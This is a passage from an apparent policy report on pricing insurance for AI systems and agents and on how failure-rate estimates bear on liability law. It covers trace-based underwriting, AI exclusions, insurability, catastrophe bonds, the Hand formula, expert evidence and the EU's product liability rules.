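Trout makes a more modest case for insuring the companies that build frontier models. Even if insurers can't price one company's technical risk precisely, a crude premium makes the company pay now for part of a future catastrophe that it would otherwise be inclined to play down. This is a reasonable argument for making firms buy insurance, but it is less useful to a small deployer who wants to know whether $411,000 is a fair price.

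### Prices based on measured performance

In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch argue that traditional insurance is poorly suited to systems that change because it relies so heavily on past data and well-understood failures. They suggest guarantees that pay when an AI system's measured performance falls below a set level, premiums that rise with usage, and lower prices for firms that can show good testing and monitoring.

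Munich Re has sold a product of the first kind, aiSure, since 2018. According to Leung and colleagues, a company guarantees its AI system's performance to its customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The price depends on volume, and each guarantee has its own limit.

Such a guarantee is much easier to price than cover for rare disasters. Suppose a vendor promises that its software will misread no more than 1% of invoices, and tests put the true rate at 0.8%. Over 10,000 invoices, the measured rate would exceed 1% by chance only about 1 time in 100. The insurer's main worry is that the true rate will change. But the guarantee covers frequent errors that a test can count, so it is little help in judging whether the same software will one day pay a fraudster $5 million.

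An actuary could reply that insurers have long worked with thin data. Credibility theory was developed because most employers had too few accidents for insurers to base their rates on their own records alone, and US standards allow actuaries to use judgement where no suitable outside data exist. An actuary can take the mean of the prior from a test score and correct it with later claims. Existing methods can also produce the discounts and surcharges that Schneider and Szpruch want. The table shows how the invented deployer's estimated rate would change after its next 2 million tasks.

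| Incidents next year | If deployers differ widely | If deployers are much alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 62%, to 0.15 per million | Falls 36%, to 0.91 |
| One | Rises 15%, to 0.46 | Falls 24%, to 1.09 |

In the right-hand column even a year with one incident earns a discount, because the insurer expected nearly three.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schneider and Szpruch say that whether insurers understand and measure the risk matters more than whether AI cover becomes a separate class of insurance or stays inside existing policies. The actuary's methods still need a believable prior, and a small deployer's price would depend almost entirely on it.

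### Pricing from records of agents' actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* prices a single task that an agent performs for one customer, together with its trace (the record of every step the agent took), rather than a firm's whole year. The method, called trace-economic underwriting, sorts the steps into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each step on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. A completely reversible step scores zero, whatever its other ratings.

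Fixed rules turn the scores, the customer's assets and the policy terms into an expected claim:

expected claim = chance of a loss × attribution factor × (1 − customer's share) × average payment after the deductible and limit

Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the attribution factor is 0.8, the customer bears 10%, and the deductible is $10,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $90,000, or about $1,300.

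In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, a single price for everyone using the same AI product missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces missed it by $569. The comparison favours traces by construction because the simulation's rules calculated the "true" losses from the same traces and customer details. The $569 error shows that trace-based pricing can reproduce those rules, but the simulation doesn't test how well either pricing method would predict a real claim.

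The results from real agents are more modest. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. In another test, on 1,000 such records, the score was used to decide when to review or block an action before it took effect. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% and required reviewing 19% of tasks, compared with 51% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection. The agents' actions were real, but the dollar losses again came from the rules.

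Experts reviewed 300 of the rules' labels and accepted 295 unchanged. According to the study, this supports the rules but doesn't confirm the size of the losses, which the study based on public incidents because no file of closed claims exists. It also limits the method to agents with defined tasks and permissions. An insurer could compare an agent's invoice processing this month with last month's, but it has no such history for an agent that sets its own goals.

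Better measurement didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. When premiums included a small charge for bad years, they covered claims and administration in only 24% of cases. A much larger charge raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought cover.

### Silent cover, exclusions and explicit policies

Most insurers did not price AI agents in any of these ways in 2026. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the exposure is in cyber, professional and general liability policies with no reference to AI. Insurers have charged nothing for this exposure, and courts may have to decide whether the policies cover it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

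Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion that also applies to directors' and professional liability. By April, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The law firm Fenwick warns that narrower definitions, which a customer could easily overlook, may also reduce cover, so a firm with four policies could find that none fully covers an AI failure.

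A few specialists sell explicit AI cover. Leung and colleagues list policies from Armilla, with limits up to $25 million, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Trout's employer), with limits up to $50 million and a required audit. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much cover. They think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and models. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

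Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the pairings with any visible position on coverage, 53% were claimed as covered, 20% were excluded and the rest were unclear. They treat the 53% as an upper limit, since the figures come largely from marketing material and the actual contracts may cover less.

A policy's wording can matter more than its headline limit. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers control accumulation risk by excluding, for now, losses from failures of the underlying AI model, including its hallucinations. This exclusion would remove much of what a deployer wants to insure. It would also be hard to apply, because a claims adjuster would have to work out whether the model or the deployer's own software caused the error. The adjuster could rerun the prompt on the model alone, but the same prompt can produce a different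 answer each time.

Policies also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a chatbot gives 30 customers the same wrong answer and each loses $250,000. The policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, both per event. If the 30 losses are one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If they are separate events, it pays 30 × $200,000, or $6 million. The World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers fought over a similar question after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with billions of dollars at stake.

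It is unclear how much of today's pricing is based on estimated failure rates. Performance guarantees are the most likely to be priced this way, since they pay out on a measured rate, but Munich Re doesn't publish its losses on them. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both evaluate AI systems, but neither had sold this kind of cover for two full years by May 2026, so they can't have learned much from their claims. I know of no insurer that has published how it turns a test score into a premium for an AI agent. For now, insurers probably set the discounts for safeguards, the sector factors and above all the accumulation loading by judgement, even where they start from a measured failure rate.

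### Which AI failures are insurable

Leung and colleagues judge AI risks by six traditional tests of insurability. Four of them separate a deployer's routine failures from larger disasters: whether losses are independent, whether anyone can measure their probability, whether the possible loss has a limit, and whether customers can afford the premium. They don't rate a societal disaster, so the last column here shows how the tests apply to the disasters that Trout and colleagues describe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

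| Test | Routine failure, such as a wrong answer | Failure at a model provider | Societal disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | Yes | No | No |
| Measurable probability | Yes | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Bounded maximum loss | Yes | No | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes | No | No, for full private cover |

The first column is slightly too optimistic. Leung and colleagues argue that insurers can price hallucinations, partly on the grounds that several already quote for the risk. But a quote shows that an insurer is willing to take the risk, and is only weak evidence that it knows the probability. Wrong answers are also independent only when they come from a deployer's own data, instructions or customers. If a model update causes them, the loss belongs in the second column.

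The second column depends on how much cover the deployer wants. Leung and colleagues say that a premium large enough to cover the maximum shared loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay. In the invented example, $1 million of cover against a shared defect cost $102,000 a year, which some deployers might accept. At the same rate, $50 million of cover would cost $5.1 million a year, and few would pay that for protection against a 1-in-500-year event. Small limits may therefore be insurable even though full cover isn't.

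Even the largest private policies are tiny compared with the losses from a societal disaster. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, which is more than 200,000 times the $50 million limit.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection can make even routine failures uninsurable if the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose 100 careful deployers each expect to lose $100,000 a year and 100 careless ones each expect to lose $700,000. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge each at least $400,000. The careful firms may go without insurance, and if they do, the insurer has to charge the remaining firms at least $700,000 each.

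*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* simulates the same spiral. With one price per product, low-stakes customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-stakes customers left, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial firms.

Tests and usage records could prevent this by letting deployers prove that they are careful, but only if customers agree to them. techUK (2026), reporting on a panel about lessons from cyber insurance, says that companies often chose the insurers that asked the fewest questions about security. An insurer that requires a month of testing may likewise lose customers to one that requires only a two-page form.

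Trout and colleagues offer some evidence that strict insurers do better in the end. The best-performing quarter of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups paid out a much smaller share of premiums in claims than the market average from 2018 to 2024. But this comparison selects insurers by their results, so some of the gap would appear even if every insurer were equally careful and a few were lucky. A more useful test would be whether insurers that required stronger security one year had fewer claims the next.

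### Mutuals, bonds and backstops

When a private insurer can't carry a risk alone, its customers can share the risk through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues suggest one for frontier AI companies, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Members of a mutual have a strong reason to check one another's safety, because each helps pay for the others' accidents. Leung and colleagues think deployers with similar uses of AI could also form pools that pay small losses and buy reinsurance for large ones.

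A pool of deployers works well for routine failures but badly for a defect in a shared AI model, because each new member that uses the model adds as much to total claims as the one before. To cover such defects, the pool needs members that depend on different providers, or outside funding.

With a catastrophe bond, outside investors put up, say, $100 million and receive interest, and the insurer keeps the money if the event named in the bond happens. Because the investors hand over the cash in advance, the insurer can count on being paid, but this makes the cover expensive. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for a specific set of large AI disasters, with terms that would also reward higher safety standards.

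Some supporters hope that bond prices would also show how likely investors think a disaster is. But if a bond pays 6% a year above a safe investment, investors probably think the yearly chance of losing their money is below 6% and want the rest as compensation for taking the risk. Nuclear insurers' premiums were hard to interpret for the same reason. Trout and colleagues add that AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before anyone bought the bond. AI bonds still lack an agreed event that would trigger payment.

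Only governments have enough money to cover the largest losses. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act splits the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar arrangement for AI would let private insurers take on a known amount of risk, and the government could demand security measures in return for its coverage.

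Backstops can also make firms careless. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until Congress created a federal backstop. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it weakened firms' incentives to reduce their risk. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue, and its second layer makes every operator pay for a serious accident at any plant.

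Leung and colleagues expect the simplest responses to come first. Model providers already promise to defend customers against some copyright claims, and deployers can arrange a second provider on their own. Mutual pools could follow in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. They expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to consider one.

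## Using failure-rate estimates in liability law

A liability insurer's price depends partly on what the deployer would owe the people it harms, which courts and legislators decide. An estimated failure rate can help a court decide whether a firm should have bought a safeguard, or whether a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It can also affect damages. Legislators who make insurance compulsory need to estimate possible losses to set the minimum cover.

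### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add developing frontier AI to the list. Running a bank's customer-service chatbot would almost certainly not count as abnormally dangerous.

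US product liability is nominally strict, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a shift towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. A plaintiff who blames the design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Only manufacturing defects still lead to strict liability in practice. Since every copy of an AI model is the same, most of its faults would probably count as design defects.

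*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that negligence and strict liability also differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity firms undertake. Suppose a deployer has taken every reasonable precaution, and its agent earns $0.10 a task but causes an expected $0.18 of harm to others. Under negligence the deployer owes nothing for that harm and keeps the agent running, but under strict liability it must pay for the harm, so it expects to lose $0.08 a task and stops.

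Under strict liability, a firm's liability insurance often covers injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers, and customers pay for this duplicate coverage through higher prices. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this extra cost could exceed the benefit of fewer accidents.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

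B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the right-hand side is the expected harm it would prevent.

The invented deployer plans to run 2 million tasks next year, and an average incident costs $250,000. Suppose its customers bear all of that. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would halve the number of incidents, so the expected harm it prevents is

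1/2 × 2 × (incidents per million tasks) × $250,000

| Basis of the estimate | Incidents per million tasks | Expected harm prevented | Safeguard due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers differ widely | 0.40 | $100,000 | No |
| Deployers are much alike | 1.43 | $357,000 | Yes |
| Only an even chance of a rate below 1 is justified | 1.28 | $320,000 | Yes |

The safeguard is worth its cost if the rate is above 0.8 incidents per million tasks. After the deployer's million tasks without an incident, the chance that its true rate is that high is 16% under the wide prior and 85% under the narrow one, so the outcome of the case depends on the choice of prior.

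A court also has to ignore what it learned from the accident, because the deployer had to decide on the safeguard beforehand. Suppose the first incident happens 100,000 tasks into the year. Under the wide prior, the failure-rate estimate then rises from 0.40 to 1.11, and the safeguard's estimated value rises from $100,000 to $278,000. The court should use the $100,000 figure.

Courts can also make a mistake by applying the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", to the failure rate. If the safeguard cost only $75,000, the formula would require it even under the wide prior, because it would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm. But there is a 61% chance that the true rate is too low to justify that cost. A court that asked whether the true rate was probably high enough would wrongly excuse the deployer, because the formula depends on the average of the possible rates. For rare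 failures, a few high rates can account for most of that average.

Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Trout notes that they mostly compare a firm's conduct with the best practices of its industry. Weil adds that they ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver who crashed was speeding or texting, and not whether the trip was worth the risk. An AI developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which wouldn't require a failure rate.

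### What courts ask of expert evidence

A party that wants a court to rely on a failure rate will usually need an expert witness. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors to consider in this decision, and it later extended the screening duty to all expert testimony. The table applies these factors to the two kinds of estimate.

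| *Daubert* factor | Credibility estimate | Catastrophe model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? | Yes for the formula, but perhaps not for this prior | Only in part, since no AI catastrophe has occurred |
| Have other experts reviewed and published it? | Yes, over more than a century | Yes for storms, but hardly at all for AI |
| Does it have a known error rate and standards for its use? | Calculable if the prior is right; actuarial standards apply | Unknown error rate; actuarial standards apply to some models |
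| Does the relevant field accept it? | Yes | Yes for storms, but not yet for AI |

A judge would probably admit a credibility estimate if the expert could defend the choice of collective. Claims against human accountants might be too remote to support an estimate for an AI tax adviser, because judges can exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide. An AI catastrophe model would be harder to get admitted, especially if a party used it to prove the yearly rate of an event that has never happened.

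Two experts could also both pass. One would give the jury an estimate of 0.40 and the other 1.43, and the jury would have to choose between their priors even though the data can't show which is better.

In England, judges decide most civil cases without a jury, so they have less need to screen experts in advance. The Civil Procedure Rules limit expert evidence to what a case reasonably requires, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who pays. When opinions differ, the expert must summarise the range and give reasons for their own. An expert reporting on the hypothetical deployer would therefore have to mention both figures.

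English judges have been wary of Bayesian calculations that rest on weak data. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, the Court of Appeal objected to an expert's use of such a calculation to assess a shoe print because the statistics were too uncertain. Civil courts might be more lenient, but a deployer's opponent would surely cite the case. No court appears to have ruled on a credibility estimate or a catastrophe model for AI failures.

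### When a firm's own estimate becomes evidence

Suppose the deployer's risk team estimates 1.43 incidents per million tasks, and its managers still decline the $200,000 safeguard. After an accident, the team's report could be the plaintiff's best evidence. A firm that never made an estimate has no such report, though a court can still hold it responsible for risks it should have known about. Negligence law can therefore discourage firms from measuring the risks that a court would need to assess.

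Something similar has happened in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers often don't know which safeguards a customer had when an attack succeeded. One reason is that the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes don't want this recorded, in case it is used in a lawsuit. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that these lawyers sometimes prevent outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the firm that was attacked. The firm then can't learn from the attack, and the insurer can't use the findings to set prices.

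Trout recommends disclosure duties and holding firms liable for catastrophes even when they are not at fault. A firm that must pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. It would still have some reason, because that evidence could increase punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant.

### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurance will make most AI systems safer. Some people hope it will, because insurers would charge careless firms more. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model driverless-car crashes, which are visible and fairly frequent, but they expect chatbots and agents to give insurers the same trouble that cyber risk has.

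Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they based most premiums on revenue or industry, so customers who improved their security saved little. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should focus on reporting rules, which would at least produce data.

Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price each company's risk, but argues that even crude prices affect how much risky activity firms undertake. If an insurer charges every deployer in an industry $0.20 a task, a firm that adds a million tasks pays $200,000 more, so it will add them only if they earn more than that. The firm has no reason to buy a safeguard, though, because it pays the same rate with or without one. But an insurer can refuse to cover firms that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers did when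 they required multi-factor authentication.

This reply is sound only if the premium rises with use. If the insurer bases the premium on revenue, a bank that gives its agents ten times as many tasks without earning more will pay nothing extra.

Trout doesn't expect insurers to become good regulators without help from the law, and sets several conditions:

- **Liability** should be clear and preferably strict. Under negligence, insurers can save money by hiring better lawyers, or by keeping industry standards low so that more conduct counts as reasonable.
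- **Compulsory cover** should apply to a few frontier developers, for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more.
- **The insurer** should be a financially strong specialist, ideally a mutual. Developers shouldn't be able to use captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company.

These conditions leave out ordinary deployers. Trout thinks a broader mandate, with limits of around $100 million for both developers and deployers, would achieve little because insurers would have many small customers, put little effort into each and wait for claims data. This view fits the studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, in which cover for catastrophic pollution appears to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. Trout's position on insurance for ordinary deployers is therefore fairly close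 to that of Schwarcz and Wolff.

### Weil's damages for uninsurable risk

Neither side's approach makes a firm pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it or stop the courts from working. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, proposes to charge for that risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, its developer or deployer would pay punitive damages for the disaster it risked. One plaintiff's share would be

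S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the firm pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury also halves that risk, E_P is 1. If halving the injury reduces the risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

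Suppose a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $10 million. A plaintiff with $1 million of the $5 million in compensable harm, and an average E_P, would receive an extra

$10 million × 1/5 × 1 = $2 million

The extra award would be $20 million if the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, but only $200,000 if it was 1 in 10 million. The award is proportional to a probability that nobody can check against experience.

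Weil suggests using tests of AI models to estimate expected harm. For each route to a disaster, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable system would do so. The result would be a lower bound, since evaluators may miss some routes. Evaluators could use only what the firm knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure, and would let juries choose any figure a reasonable person could have reached.

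The law would also have to change. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, says punitive damages must be available even when nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. The US Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, which would rule out most awards like the $20 million one.

The proposal also depends on how often smaller harms give warning of a disaster. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 such warnings for each disaster, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

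### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. The corrected text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products.

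| What the deployer does | Its position under the new rules |
|---|---|
| Sells an AI agent under its own brand | Manufacturer |
| Develops an agent for its own use | Manufacturer |
| Substantially modifies another firm's system, outside that firm's control, and puts it into service | Treated as the manufacturer |
| Uses another firm's system unchanged | Usually not liable under these rules |

A deployer that counts as a manufacturer is also liable for a defective AI model it built into its product, though it can try to recover what it pays from the model's provider. It can't avoid liability to the victim by contract. It also can't argue that the product was safe at launch if a later software update under its control caused the defect.

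The rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and any data used for work. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account must rely on other law. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear such losses. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules.

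The Directive also reduces the advantage of hiding evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, though not the results of tests it never ran. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, so a deployer with good failure records may be better off than one with none.

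Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive sets no maximum failure rate, and no liability law appears to set one for AI systems in general. Courts have nevertheless used estimated rates for other products. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), decided under the UK's version of the old directive, the English High Court compared the ten-year replacement rate of the claimants' hip implants with the rates for other implants. The claimants lost because they couldn't prove that their implants were materially worse.

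A court could make the same comparison for driverless cars, because crash counts and mileage are available. For most AI agents, it would have no reliable failure rate for the product or its competitors.
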